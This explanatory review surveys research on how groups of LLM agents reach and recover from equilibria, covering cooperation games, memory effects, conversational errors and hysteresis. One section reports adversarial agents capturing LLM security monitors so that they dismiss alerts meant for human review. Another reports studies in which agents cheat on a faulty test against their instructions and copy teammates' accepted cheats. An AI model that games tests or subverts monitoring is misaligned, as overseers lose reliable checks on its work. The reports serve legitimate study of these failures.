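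Groups of three in the Public Goods Game did not always follow this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B groups cooperated less as long-memory agents replaced short-memory ones, falling from 47.4% with no long-memory agents to 28.2% with one and 15.9% with two. But Llama-4-Scout cooperated more with one long-memory agent (88.7%) or two (90.1%) than with none (82.6%) or three (45.8%). Averaging the equilibria of the uniform groups therefore can't predict a mixed group's equilibrium.

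A longer history also makes a longer prompt, which could impair a model's decisions. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced the older rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. When only the latest 2 rounds were real, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, Llama-4-Scout's from 2.2% to 87.9% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 3.4% to 36.3%. Prompt length was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the low cooperation alone. For Llama-4-Scout, the benefit shrank as more real rounds remained, with cooperation falling to 45.6% with 20 and 11.6% with 40.

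The invented records did more than remove bad memories. Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 45.0% of the time when it saw just 2 real rounds, about half as often as when it saw those plus 78 rounds of invented cooperation. A long record can thus support cooperation if its content is cooperative. This raises the possibility that some long-memory groups are bistable, with a cooperative record sustaining cooperation and a hostile one sustaining defection. The experiment can't confirm this because the software replaced the history again every round, which is a lasting change in conditions. A test would insert the cooperative record once and let real rounds gradually push it out. (Experiments that delete stored records raise related questions, which come later.)

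Written reasoning had a large effect on cooperation, but not always in the same direction. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the Trust Game when it gave only its move, and 6.9% when it reasoned first. Gemma-3-12B showed the opposite pattern in the Public Goods Game, cooperating 0% of the time without reasoning and 53% with it. Cooperation can also decline without written reasoning, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 96.8% with 2 rounds of history to 25.3% with 80. The paper's conclusion that reasoning worsens the decline relies partly on a comparison that picks, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm.

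### Clusters that form and collapse

Changing memory length can also turn a steady equilibrium into a fluctuating one. Hishiki and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma among a hundred agents on a plane. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and had random personality scores, such as for agreeableness. The study ran ten trials of 500 steps for each memory length, defined as the number of encounters an agent remembered per neighbour.

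| Remembered encounters | Mean cooperation | Typical fluctuation within a trial | Mean number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 4.5 points | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 10.8 points | 3.8 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 10.2 points | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 4.6 points | 2.5 |

Without memory, the agents gathered into large, stable groups of cooperators. When they remembered one encounter, these groups repeatedly formed, but defectors invaded them and they collapsed. When they remembered three, the agents soon scattered and defected almost all the time.

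Cooperation was highest without memory in Hishiki's experiments but usually low without it in those of Liu and colleagues. This may be largely because the two studies define "no memory" differently. Hishiki's agents always saw their neighbours' current strategies, even when they remembered no encounters, so they were closer to Liu's agents with one round of history than to those with none.

Personality also affected cooperation. When Hishiki and colleagues left the personality scores out of the prompt, cooperation still fell as memory grew, from 96.2% without memory to 83.4%, 75.0% and 50.9% with one, two and three remembered encounters. With three, the population kept cycling instead of collapsing. The researchers suggest that agents with distrustful personalities start the defections that others then remember. This condition had only three trials per memory length.

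The agents' written reasons may help explain how memory affected their behavior. Hishiki and colleagues scored the tone of sentences about the past from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). In the first 30 steps, the score averaged 0.49 without memory and −0.09 with three remembered encounters. They conclude that the model itself interprets a longer record more negatively. But agents can defect on each other many times in 30 steps, so the tone may partly reflect earlier defections.

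Both studies provide evidence about where agents settle, but not about how fast they would return there after a shock, because neither applied a separate shock and measured the recovery. The closest thing in Hishiki's simulation is that 3% of the agents' strategies flip at random at every step. These flips never stop, so they are part of normal conditions.

### What it means to return to a cycle

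If a group's cooperation rate cycles even without a shock, the group has no fixed level to return to after one. Suppose the rate swings regularly between 40% and 80%, completing a cycle every 40 rounds. It passes its average of 60% twice per cycle without staying there, so the time it takes to return to 60% after a shock would mostly depend on where in the cycle the shock ended.

Alternatively, the group could count as recovered once its cooperation swings over the same range at the same pace as before, even if the cycle now runs early or late. If the shock delays this group by 10 rounds, a quarter of a cycle, its cooperation will differ from that of an identical group without the shock by up to 28 points in every later cycle. A round-by-round comparison would show a permanent change, although the group has returned to its old pattern. The delay counts as damage only if someone needs the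 group to cooperate at particular times.

Recovery needs a looser definition when cycles are irregular. The clusters in Hishiki's simulation form and collapse partly by chance, so even two undisturbed trials drift out of step. Here one can compare the distribution of cooperation over a long period, including its average, its range and the time between collapses, with that of undisturbed groups. The group has recovered when these match, apart from chance differences. The period must cover several cycles, so this method can only date the recovery to within several cycles.

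Averaging many trials gives a smoother curve but can be misleading. With one remembered encounter, undisturbed cooperation fluctuates by about 10.8 points around 26%. The average of ten independent trials at a given step therefore has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between ten shocked and ten undisturbed trials has a standard error of about 4.8. Only differences of roughly 10 points or more would stand out. A shock that breaks up every cluster at once also synchronizes the trials. Their average rises and falls at first, then flattens as the trials drift out of sync. This looks like a gradual recovery, even though each trial may have been on its normal cycle the whole time.

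The timing of the shock may also matter, as in the simulated ecosystem with a regular cycle, so the experimenter should apply the shock at several points in the cycle and report the results for each point separately.

### Longer memory does not always reduce cooperation

Training can change how strongly a model responds to a longer history. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) followed seven families of small models (at most 8 billion parameters) through three stages of training. The models first learned to continue text, then learned from example answers, and finally from preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played for 200 rounds and saw either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

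Averaged over six games, the longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 points at the first stage, 8.1 at the second and 10.9 at the third. Cooperation rose in five of the seven families at the first stage but fell in all seven at both later stages. The difference between the drops at the second and third stages was small enough to be due to chance. A group's equilibrium could therefore change when its operator updates the model, even if the group's memory and the rules of the game stay the same.

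The direction of the effect can also differ between finished models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examined how often agents do each other favours. Full interaction history raised this rate from 71% to 87.5% for a Gemini model, lowered it slightly for a GPT model and hardly changed it for a DeepSeek model.

Older mathematical models of cooperation also disagree on whether longer memory helps. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) finds that it can help cooperation evolve in small groups, because players can match punishment more precisely to what others did. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023), remembering slightly more than one round of payoffs can considerably increase cooperation. But Hishiki and colleagues review other models in which longer memory traps players in mutual punishment, or in which an intermediate length works best.

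### Settling faster into a worse state

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) give the clearest warning about comparing times across memory lengths in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. They placed 16 agents on networks where each agent had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours tried to choose the same letter out of ten. Each agent remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. They did 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each.

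Mehdizadeh and Hilbert defined a run's final level as the average number of letters still in use over the last 50 rounds, and its settling time as the first round after which the number never again rose more than half a letter above that level. Increasing memory from 2 to 10 interactions lengthened the settling time from 419 to 615 rounds in networks with short paths between agents, but shortened it from 926 to 190 rounds in networks with tighter clusters and longer paths.

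Longer memory left more competing letters in use in both kinds of network, so the second result is not clearly an improvement. The clustered groups with long memories settled quickly because each neighbourhood soon fixed on its own letter. If the experimenters had timed how long groups took to reach a single shared letter, groups that stayed divided would never have counted as settled. Return times after a shock can mislead in the same way, although these runs began without any agreement and involved no shock.

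Suppose the twenty agents with the shared pot normally cooperate at 90% with a short memory and at 40% with a long one. A shock reduces cooperation to 20% in both groups, and both then recover exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per round. The short-memory group takes about 13 rounds to come within 5 points of its normal level, and the long-memory group takes about 7. The long-memory group returns sooner only because its cooperation fell by 20 points rather than 70.

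## Do agents recover once a disturbance is removed?

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tested directly what happens to a group of agents after a disturbance ends. They took control of half the agents in a group, then gave up control and watched the remaining agents. Interpreting such a test requires knowing whether the disturbance really ended, how long the researchers watched, and what an undisturbed group would have done in the same time.

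### Twelve agents judging an alert

Each group consisted of twelve agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. They acted as security monitors and either escalated an alert for human review or dismissed it as harmless. The alert was deliberately borderline and stayed the same throughout a run. In each round, the software drew twelve random pairs, so an agent had two encounters per round on average. Each agent chose without seeing its partner's current choice, and its prompt included the rule that matching the partner earned points. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters.

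Each run began with 15 undisturbed rounds, in which the agents dismissed the alert about 53% of the time. Magistrali and Shani then replaced six agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss. They called a group captured when, at the end of three rounds in a row, at least three quarters of the honest agents (five of the six) had dismissed the alert in their latest choice.

Once a group was captured, the researchers ended the attack in one of three ways. They replaced the adversaries with new honest agents with empty memories, made the adversaries honest but gave them memories from the captured group, or removed the adversaries, leaving only the six honest agents.

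To judge recovery, they compared the average probability of dismissal in the last five rounds observed with the average in the last five rounds before the attack. A single run counted as recovered if the two differed by at most 5 percentage points. The average over all runs counted as recovered if it ended within a range forecast in advance and stayed within 5 percentage points of its baseline for five rounds in a row.

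| How the attack ended | Runs | Rounds watched | Final dismissal rate | Did the average recover? | Single runs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries replaced | 4 | 55 | 52.2% | yes | 4 |
| Adversaries made honest | 4 | 60 | 54.6% | yes | 3 |
| Adversaries removed | 4 | 90 | 53.5% | yes | 1 |
| Adversaries replaced (repeat) | 8 | 55 | within forecast range | inconclusive | 4 |

### When the average returns but single runs do not

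After the adversaries were removed, the average returned to baseline, but three of the four runs did not. This can happen because deviations in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if four runs end 8 points above their baselines, 7 below, 9 above and 10 below, their average is exactly at the baseline even though none has recovered by the 5-point rule.

A run can also miss the 5-point limit by chance. In undisturbed groups of twelve, the dismissal rate varied by about 6.3 points from round to round. If rounds are independent, the difference between two five-round averages varies by about 4 points, so roughly one undisturbed run in five would fail the test. Groups of six fluctuate more, so about three in ten would fail. Magistrali and Shani's simulation, in which every group eventually returns, predicted that between three and seven of eight runs would pass a similar test. Four passes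 in eight runs are therefore weak evidence of lasting change.

The average over runs is less noisy, but its forecast range was too wide because Magistrali and Shani calculated it for single runs. For the replacement runs, the range was 47.1% to 60.6%. Under their model, at most one in a thousand four-run averages would fall outside such a range, so passing this part of the test is only weak evidence for the model.

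The repeat with eight runs was inconclusive because it met only half of the rule for averages. Its final average was within the forecast range, but by round 55 the average had never stayed within 5 points of its baseline for five rounds in a row. Chance does not explain this very well, because an average over eight runs should vary by only about 2.2 points from round to round. If the average had returned to baseline, it would have been within 5 points in about 97% of rounds. It probably stayed several points away much of the time. Either the attack had a lasting effect in these runs, or the five rounds used as the baseline were unusual. Running undisturbed copies of the same groups alongside them would have helped show which.

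Every run in the four-run tests left the captured state quickly when judged by the agents' choices instead of their probabilities. Magistrali and Shani counted an exit after three rounds in a row below the threshold, and most exits came within three to six rounds, close to the minimum. But all four groups whose adversaries had been removed met the definition of capture again between rounds 48 and 56. This may have been due to chance rather than a delayed effect of the attack. In a separate experiment, chance fluctuations alone led three of six undisturbed groups to meet the definition within 60 rounds.

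### Five rounds of attack or thirty

Because the attack lasted until capture, its length differed between runs. Magistrali and Shani therefore also attacked groups for exactly 5 or 30 rounds, with eight runs of each length, then replaced the adversaries and watched for 30 more rounds. At the end, the dismissal rate was 52.9% after the 5-round attack (baseline 52.9%) and 53.1% after the 30-round attack (baseline 54.3%). For each attack length, five of the eight runs recovered individually.

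The agents' short memory probably explains why the longer attack did no more lasting damage. Agents remember five encounters and have two per round, so new encounters replace the old ones in about two and a half rounds. After that, the attack can affect them only through their later choices, the feedback b in the toy example. In the response curve fitted to the undisturbed rounds, a 10-point rise in everyone's dismissal rate leads to a further rise of only about 4.7 points, so the effect dies out. For a second stable state to exist, a 10-point rise would have to lead to a further rise of more than 10 points somewhere on the curve, but the steepest part gives about 6. These groups therefore differ from the memoryless groups, which stayed flipped after their stubborn agents had gone.

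Recovery was too fast for the experiment to measure its rate. The planned estimate required the dismissal rate to stay more than one point above the baseline for at least the first three rounds of recovery, which didn't happen after either the short or the long attack. The experiment shows that the average returned to the baseline, but not whether the return was exponential.

The result of the 30-round attack was again inconclusive for a second alert, which had a lower normal dismissal rate. All eight runs ended within 5 points of their own baselines, but their average of 22.9% was a quarter of a point below the forecast range. The rule tested the forecast's accuracy as well as recovery, so a group could recover and still not pass.

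The attack had ended in all these tests, apart from what remained in the five-slot memories. None of the recovery runs had a matched control run, but separate undisturbed groups averaged 52.8% over 60 rounds, so there is no sign of a large drift that could have been mistaken for recovery. The results apply to one model. Magistrali and Shani also screened Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, but these gave nearly the same answer to each alert every time, which left too little variation for the forecasts.

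### Little warning before capture

Magistrali and Shani also looked back at 84 runs for warning signs before the 18 captures among them. In windows of six rounds, they measured the variance of the agents' choices and the similarity of successive rounds, which should both rise near a tipping point. Each signal scored 0.58, and the two together scored 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An alarm based on variance, set to go off in at most 10% of the control windows, went off before only one capture.

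Six rounds are very few for estimating a variance. But better data might not help much, because if these groups have only one stable state, outside pressure or a chance fluctuation causes capture, and recovery need not slow down beforehand.

### Disturbances kept out of memory

If shocks persist because a lasting record carries them forward, those that leave no record should fade. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives some support for this. In its simulations, groups of agents wrote increasingly similar texts over 200 rounds. The researchers periodically added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts without storing them in memory. The passages changed the conversation only temporarily before it became repetitive again. Each passage was gone once the software stopped adding it, although the agents' replies to it could have left traces. The researchers compared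 only three disturbed runs with the ordinary simulation.

How a loop stores its text also matters for single models. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) repeatedly fed a model its own output and inserted up to 400 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text. In a loop with limited memory, many runs immediately jumped to a different kind of text, but fewer than half were still there at the end. In loops that kept appending new text to the old, the effect of the insertion built up gradually. Checking only the first few steps would therefore have overestimated the lasting effect in the first kind of loop and underestimated it in the second.

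### Cheating after a rejection

An example of bad behaviour remains even after the behaviour is rejected. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did.

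Vaid then changed the record of the same cheat. When it showed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this only to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Unlike honest teammates' code, a rejected cheat still shows an agent a method that passes the test.

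In these experiments, the decision about the cheat changed but the cheat stayed in the record, so the disturbance had not clearly ended. This is similar to posting a correction in the twenty agents' shared log without deleting the false report. Vaid observed one submission after each change and did not test whether removing the rejected cheat would stop the copying.

Moving agents to a new problem is a better test of recovery. After a first problem with an accepted cheat on record, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of control agents, whose first record had also been empty. Each group had 84 conversations. The first problem remained in the agent's context, usually together with the agent's own cheating, so agents may have been repeating themselves. In another of Vaid's tests, agents copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt in 72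 of 84 cases.

The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In that setup, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. With 168 agents in each group, the standard error of this 7-point difference is about 5 points, so it may be due to chance. The notes evidently carried over much less than the full conversation did. Vaid gave agents only one new problem, so it is unclear whether the 70% rate would have fallen over several.

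In larger networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one programming problem, while all 3,055 submissions on a second problem followed the rule. This shows that the spread of cheating depends on the problem. It doesn't show that agents who had cheated stopped, because each agent worked on only one problem. Susceptibility also varies between models. Nearly all these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

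### Wrong turns in long conversations

A single model can produce its own disturbance by answering too early. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks with the requirements stated either all at once or one at a time over several turns. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when requirements came gradually. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a solution, and then rely on it when later information contradicted it. Laban and colleagues conclude that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

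The experiment included a control that put the same pieces of information into a single message, which ruled out that splitting and rewording the task had made it harder. But the conversation ended once the last requirement had been given, so the model had little time to recover, and its earlier answers were still in the context. The result is strong evidence that a wrong start immediately lowers performance, but not that the effect is permanent.

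In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the damage came from those earlier answers by replaying completed conversations with five models. They kept the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". After the change, 303 of the 595 failed conversations succeeded and 195 of the 1,329 successful ones failed, which raised the overall success rate from 69% to 75%. In a smaller set of conversations, repeating the neutral word until each reply had its original length worked just as well, so the shorter context did not explain the improvement.

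The 51% of failures that turned into successes overstates the effect, because some failed conversations would succeed on a second try anyway. Still, the experiment shows that a model's earlier replies can make its final answer worse, but often contain something that answer depends on. The experiment measured only the final answer to a fixed set of user messages, and a real user might have responded differently to different replies.

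Models can perform very badly on the first turn after an error. In *DiagFlowBench* (2026), models guided users through a diagnostic procedure, and some users made remarks that were not part of it. When models mishandled such a remark, they identified the correct next step on the following turn only 1% to 9% of the time, compared with 70% to 84% in clean conversations. When they handled the remark well, they carried on normally. The user had returned to the procedure by the following turn, so the disturbance had ended, but one turn is too short to distinguish slow recovery from no recovery. The conversations in which models made errors may also have been harder to begin with.

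Telling a model to start over often doesn't restore its performance. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared models that had been pressed towards a wrong answer with the same models in a clean conversation, across 14 combinations of model and question set. An instruction to reset and a retraction by the user each restored the clean performance in only 2 of the 14. Both left the text of the earlier pressure in the conversation, as happened with Vaid's rejected cheats. A neutral summary of the conversation restored the clean performance in 11 combinations, and a fresh context restored it in all 14.

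These failures vary across models, and training can reduce them. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in Laban's tests shrank from 39% to 33% with newer models, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained smaller models to respond to information given gradually over a conversation as they would if they had received it all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

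Feedback from the surroundings may also help agents recover. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the true state of a simulated household at each step with the state that agents' actions implied. They found that the agents' mistaken beliefs were shallow and recoverable. However, these errors arose naturally within a task, so there was no imposed shock from whose end recovery could be timed.

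### Trying again after a failure

When an agent fails a task, its software can retry the task with or without a record of the failed attempt. The record might make the agent less likely to repeat the mistake or more likely to, and experiments have found some evidence of both.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models a failed solution to a problem and asked them to check it before writing a new one. Accuracy was typically 10% to 20% lower than when the models started from nothing. On hard problems from a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, but GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. The new solutions resembled the failed one in structure, and stating that it was wrong did not remove the effect. The failed solution stayed in the models' context throughout, and the comparison covered only one new attempt.

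A record of failure had a different effect on agents that repaired software. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 181 failed repairs by GPT-5.4 mini, restored the original files and let the agent try again with up to eight steps. It succeeded in 29.8% of cases without any record of the failure, and in 35% to 40% with a transcript, a written lesson or a list of test results, although none of these gains was statistically significant. The retry without a record is an essential control, because without it one might have credited memory with the whole 35% to 40%.

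The agent did no better with a written lesson than with the transcript it had based the lesson on. Telling the agent only that it had failed had no clear effect, so any benefit probably came from the details in the record. Those details included real test results, which the failed solutions in Cheng's experiment did not contain. That may be why the two studies differ. The choice of memory mattered less than the problem. Of the 181 failures, 63 remained unsolved in all five versions of the retry, and 17 were solved in all five.

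In the visual puzzles of *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents often repeated the same failure even when they couldn't remember it. Each retry started from an identical restored board and lasted up to 300 seconds. The earlier failure recurred in 12 of 18 retries with the history cleared, 16 of 18 with the history kept, and 15 of 18 with a structured summary. Memory may have made repeats slightly more common, but the 12 repeats without it show that most had another cause. The summaries offered little help. In an original set of 24, none contained a different plan, and 15 contained instructions to continue or retest the old one.

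An agent interrupted partway through a task can also resume from where it stopped. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared this with restarting from the beginning. After early failures, restarting completed 112 of 120 goals and resuming completed 91. Restarting matched the success rate of control runs, which had no failure. After late failures on the model's side, both methods completed 56 of 60 goals, so restarting repeated work without completing more goals. An agent that resumes after an early failure might therefore get back to work sooner but be less likely to finish the task.

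Removing the failure from the context also carries a risk, because an agent may need a record of the error to avoid pointless retries. In follow-up tests in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), some agents failed to stop after the software removed the exchange in which an error occurred.

### Distressing text followed by calming text

Emotional text is a simple way to disturb a model and then counter the disturbance. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 traumatic stories and measured the anxiety it reported. The stories more than doubled its score, according to The Jewish Press (2025). Mindfulness exercises lowered the score, but not to its original level. The scores are for the model's answers, and Ben-Zion told Fortune (2025) that AI models don't experience human emotions.

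The researchers compared the model's responses with and without the calming text, so they had a control for the effect of the exercises. But the exercises were a second intervention, and this design can't show whether the score would have fallen on its own. If the stories were still in the context, the remaining anxiety might just be a response to them. The University of Zurich noted when it announced the results that how the effect develops in longer conversations is still unknown.

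Other models may hardly react to a disturbance. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) found expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models but not in the other model families tested. Training one Gemma model on just 280 pairs of better and worse answers reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%.

### A stored emotional state

A persistent record can sometimes help an agent recover. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a small language model a stored emotional state of three numbers, which the software updated and put into the prompt at every turn. One of them, valence, measured how positive or negative the tone was. Each 25-turn conversation became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The agent counted as recovered if valence became positive after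 reaching its lowest point.

| Version | Runs recovered | Recovery at turn |
|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 of 5 | – |
| Stored state without momentum | 5 of 5 | 14 |
| Stored state with momentum 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 |
| Stored state with momentum 0.95 | 0 of 5 | – |

Subaharan concludes that the stored state made reliable recovery possible. The version without it, used as a control for memory, scored 0 of 5, partly because its valence stayed near zero throughout. The hostile turns hardly displaced it, so it had little to recover from. It would have scored best under a rule based on distance from the starting state.

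The recoveries at turn 14 also coincided with the start of the conciliatory messages. These messages pushed valence upwards, and no run followed the hostile phase with neutral messages instead. The experiment therefore shows that a stored state can help an agent follow a change in the conversation's tone, but not that the agent would have calmed down without the conciliatory messages.

Even this modest benefit disappeared when the momentum was too high. With momentum μ, the software added to each change in the state a share μ of the previous change:

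uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(sₜ − aₜ), aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here a is the stored state, u is its latest change and s is the tone of the current turn. If s stays constant, a swings around it, and each turn multiplies the size of the swings by √μ. The swings take about 27 turns to shrink to 5% of their initial size when the momentum μ is 0.8, and about 117 when it is 0.95. Subaharan tracked the agents for only 12 turns from the start of the conciliatory phase. Those with momentum 0.95 had not recovered by then, but under this rule they would have eventually if the conciliatory tone had continued.

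## How can hysteresis be told apart from slow recovery?

Subaharan's update rule shows that the agents with high momentum would have recovered later, but most groups of agents have no such rule. If cooperation among the twenty agents levels off at 75% after a shock, the experimenter needs to test whether the group is still recovering.

A system shows hysteresis when the state it settles into depends on past conditions, however slowly conditions are changed and however long one reasonably waits. *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis* (Berglund and Gentz, 2001) gives a mathematical version. When a condition, such as the reward for paying into the pot, is raised and lowered ever more slowly, there is hysteresis if the system's state still depends on whether the condition has been rising or falling, and none if the state comes to depend only on the condition's present value, through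 a continuous function.

This definition excludes mere lag. Suppose the reward changes so that equilibrium cooperation rises from 40% to 90% and then falls back, by one percentage point per round, while the group follows with a recovery rate of 0.2 per round. Actual cooperation then trails the equilibrium by about 5 points, the speed of the change divided by the recovery rate. It is too low on the way up and too high on the way down, so the two paths form a loop with a gap of about 10 points. If the equilibrium changes a tenth as fast, the gap shrinks to about one point.

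A random walk can also keep a group away from its old level, because each shock moves the state and nothing pulls it back. Agents that only imitate their own record, like those whose cooperation settled at about 73% in the example with memory kernels, behave similarly. They have no threshold, and a shock twice as large leaves twice the displacement.

Finally, the outside conditions may have changed permanently. For example, the provider may have updated the model during the shock, or the experimenter may have forgotten to restore the old reward. A new group that started at 90% would then also drift down to 75%, even though it was never exposed to the shock.

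| Explanation | After a long wait | After the same shock again | New group placed in the old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | returns | falls and returns again | stays |
| Random walk | stays displaced | falls by the same amount again | stays until the next shock |
| Changed conditions | settles at a new level | returns to the new level | moves to the new level |
| Hysteresis | settles at a new level | often changes little further | stays |

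### The dispute over unemployment

Economists have used the word "hysteresis" for several of these explanations. British unemployment peaked at 3.3% between 1945 and 1970 but was about 12% by the mid-1980s. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) asked why it had not come back down. They suggested that people with jobs, the "insiders", bargain over wages mainly to keep their own jobs. In their account, workers who lose their jobs in a bad year also lose their say in wages. The remaining insiders then set wages that keep themselves employed but are too high for firms to rehire the others. In the simplest version, employment follows a random walk, in which each year's level equals the previous year's plus an unpredictable change and possibly a steady drift.

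Blanchard and Summers formally define hysteresis as a dependence of current unemployment on its past values with coefficients that sum to one, which means that unemployment never returns to its old level after a shock. But they also use the word loosely for sums close to one, where unemployment does return, but slowly. From about a century of data, they estimated that 93% of a deviation in British unemployment carried over from one year to the next, and 90% in the United States. A rate of 93% implies slow recovery, with half of a shock gone after about ten years and three quarters after about twenty. But the standard error of the British estimate was 4 points, so the data can't rule out 100%, at which a shock would never fade.

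Blanchard and Summers also noticed that a single carry-over rate described the data poorly. Much of the persistence came from a few changes in the level around which unemployment fluctuated, such as a rise in Britain after 1920 and a fall during the Second World War. Outside causes could have produced these changes, or a few years of high unemployment could themselves have raised the level. They did not believe that the data could easily distinguish the two explanations. Experimenters can distinguish them more easily in agents, because they can start a new group under the present conditions.

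Cross (2014), in *Unemployment*, argues that equilibrium unemployment depends on its history, but sees a problem with modelling it as a random walk. He quotes the economist Stephen Nickell's point that unemployment rates stay between zero and 25%, whereas a true random walk eventually passes any limit. Cross also discusses an influential model with "partial" hysteresis, in which past unemployment affects the current rate for a while but the rate always reverts in the end. By the strict definition, this is also slow recovery.

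Some of the evidence Cross cites for lasting damage could also reflect slow recovery. One study of 190 countries found that output was still 4% to 16% lower ten years after financial and political crises. Cross treats these losses as permanent, but ten years may be too short to show that they are. At Blanchard and Summers' carry-over rate for Britain, 48% of an unemployment shock would remain after ten years even without hysteresis.

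### Many switches with different thresholds

*Hysteresis and Economics* (Cross, Grinfeld and Lamba, 2009) defines a hysteretic system as one with memory whose response does not depend on how fast the input changes. Inputs that pass through the same values in the same order produce the same sequence of outputs, whether they change quickly, slowly or with pauses. A random walk driven by an outside push doesn't meet this definition, because a push that lasts two years moves it twice as far as one that lasts a year.

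The basic example of hysteresis is a relay, a switch that turns on when the input rises to an upper threshold and off when it falls to a lower one. Between the two thresholds, it stays in whichever state it was already in. A firm that has paid to enter a market behaves the same way if it stays open at prices too low to have justified entering. The Preisach model, first developed for magnets, adds up the outputs of many relays that have different thresholds but receive the same input.

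Suppose the twenty agents are relays. Agent 1 starts paying in when the reward reaches 1 coin, agent 2 when it reaches 2, and so on up to agent 20. Each stops only when the reward falls to 5 coins below its starting point. The experimenter raises the reward to 20, so all the agents pay in, and then lowers it to 16. All of them keep paying, since the first to stop is agent 20, at 15. The experimenter then lowers the reward to 12 for a while and returns it to 16. Agents 17 to 20 stop during the drop, and a reward of 16 is too low to bring them back. Cooperation has fallen from 100% to 80% and stays there, although the reward is back at 16.

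A second drop to 12 changes nothing, because agent 16 stops only at 11. In a random walk, a second identical shock would stop another four agents. A brief rise to 20 brings all four lapsed agents back and removes every trace of the earlier drop. In general, a Preisach system retains only those highs and lows of the input that no later swing has exceeded. Repeating the same shock is therefore a simple way to distinguish this kind of hysteresis from a random walk.

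Statistical tests for a random walk are a poor way to detect hysteresis. *Complex Remanence vs. Simple Persistence* describes simulations of hysteretic systems with random, stationary inputs, which fluctuate around a fixed level. About two thirds of the outputs were also stationary, so an analyst who equated hysteresis with a random walk would have wrongly concluded that the systems producing them had no hysteresis.

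The Preisach model assumes that the response does not depend on how fast the input changes and that thresholds stay fixed. Cross questions whether either assumption holds for real economies. Both are also doubtful for language-model agents, which may need several rounds to react to a new reward and may change their thresholds as they learn. The model's relays also switch independently of one another, whereas De Marzo's memoryless agents reacted only to each other.

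### Changing a condition at several speeds

Raising and lowering a condition at several speeds shows whether a loop is more than lag. Berglund and Gentz analyse the equation

dx/dt = x − x³ + λ

where λ is the outside condition. For λ between −0.385 and 0.385, there are two stable states. At either limit, one of them meets the unstable state between them and disappears, a point called a fold. Let λ swing back and forth between −A and A, and let v be the speed of the swing.

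If A is below 0.385, the system stays near one state, and the loop's area shrinks in proportion to v. If A is well above 0.385, the system jumps between the states, and the area is

area ≈ A₀ + c v^(2/3)

where A₀ is 1.5 for this equation and c depends on A. The area thus levels off at A₀ instead of shrinking to zero. Berglund and Gentz credit this law to a 1990 paper by Jung and colleagues, who derived it for a laser with two stable states.

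The exponent comes from the slow start of each jump. Let y be the distance the system has moved from the fold, and let time t start when λ passes the fold. Apart from constants, dy/dt = y² + vt. The system hardly moves at first, and the jump begins when the three terms, roughly y/t, y² and vt, become similar in size. This happens after a time proportional to v^(−1/3). By then λ has moved a distance proportional to v × v^(−1/3) = v^(2/3) beyond the fold, which widens the loop by that amount.

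The law holds only if the sweep goes well past the folds. If a slow sweep stops short of them, the loop vanishes even though a second stable state exists. An experimenter who varies the reward too little could therefore wrongly conclude that the group always recovers.

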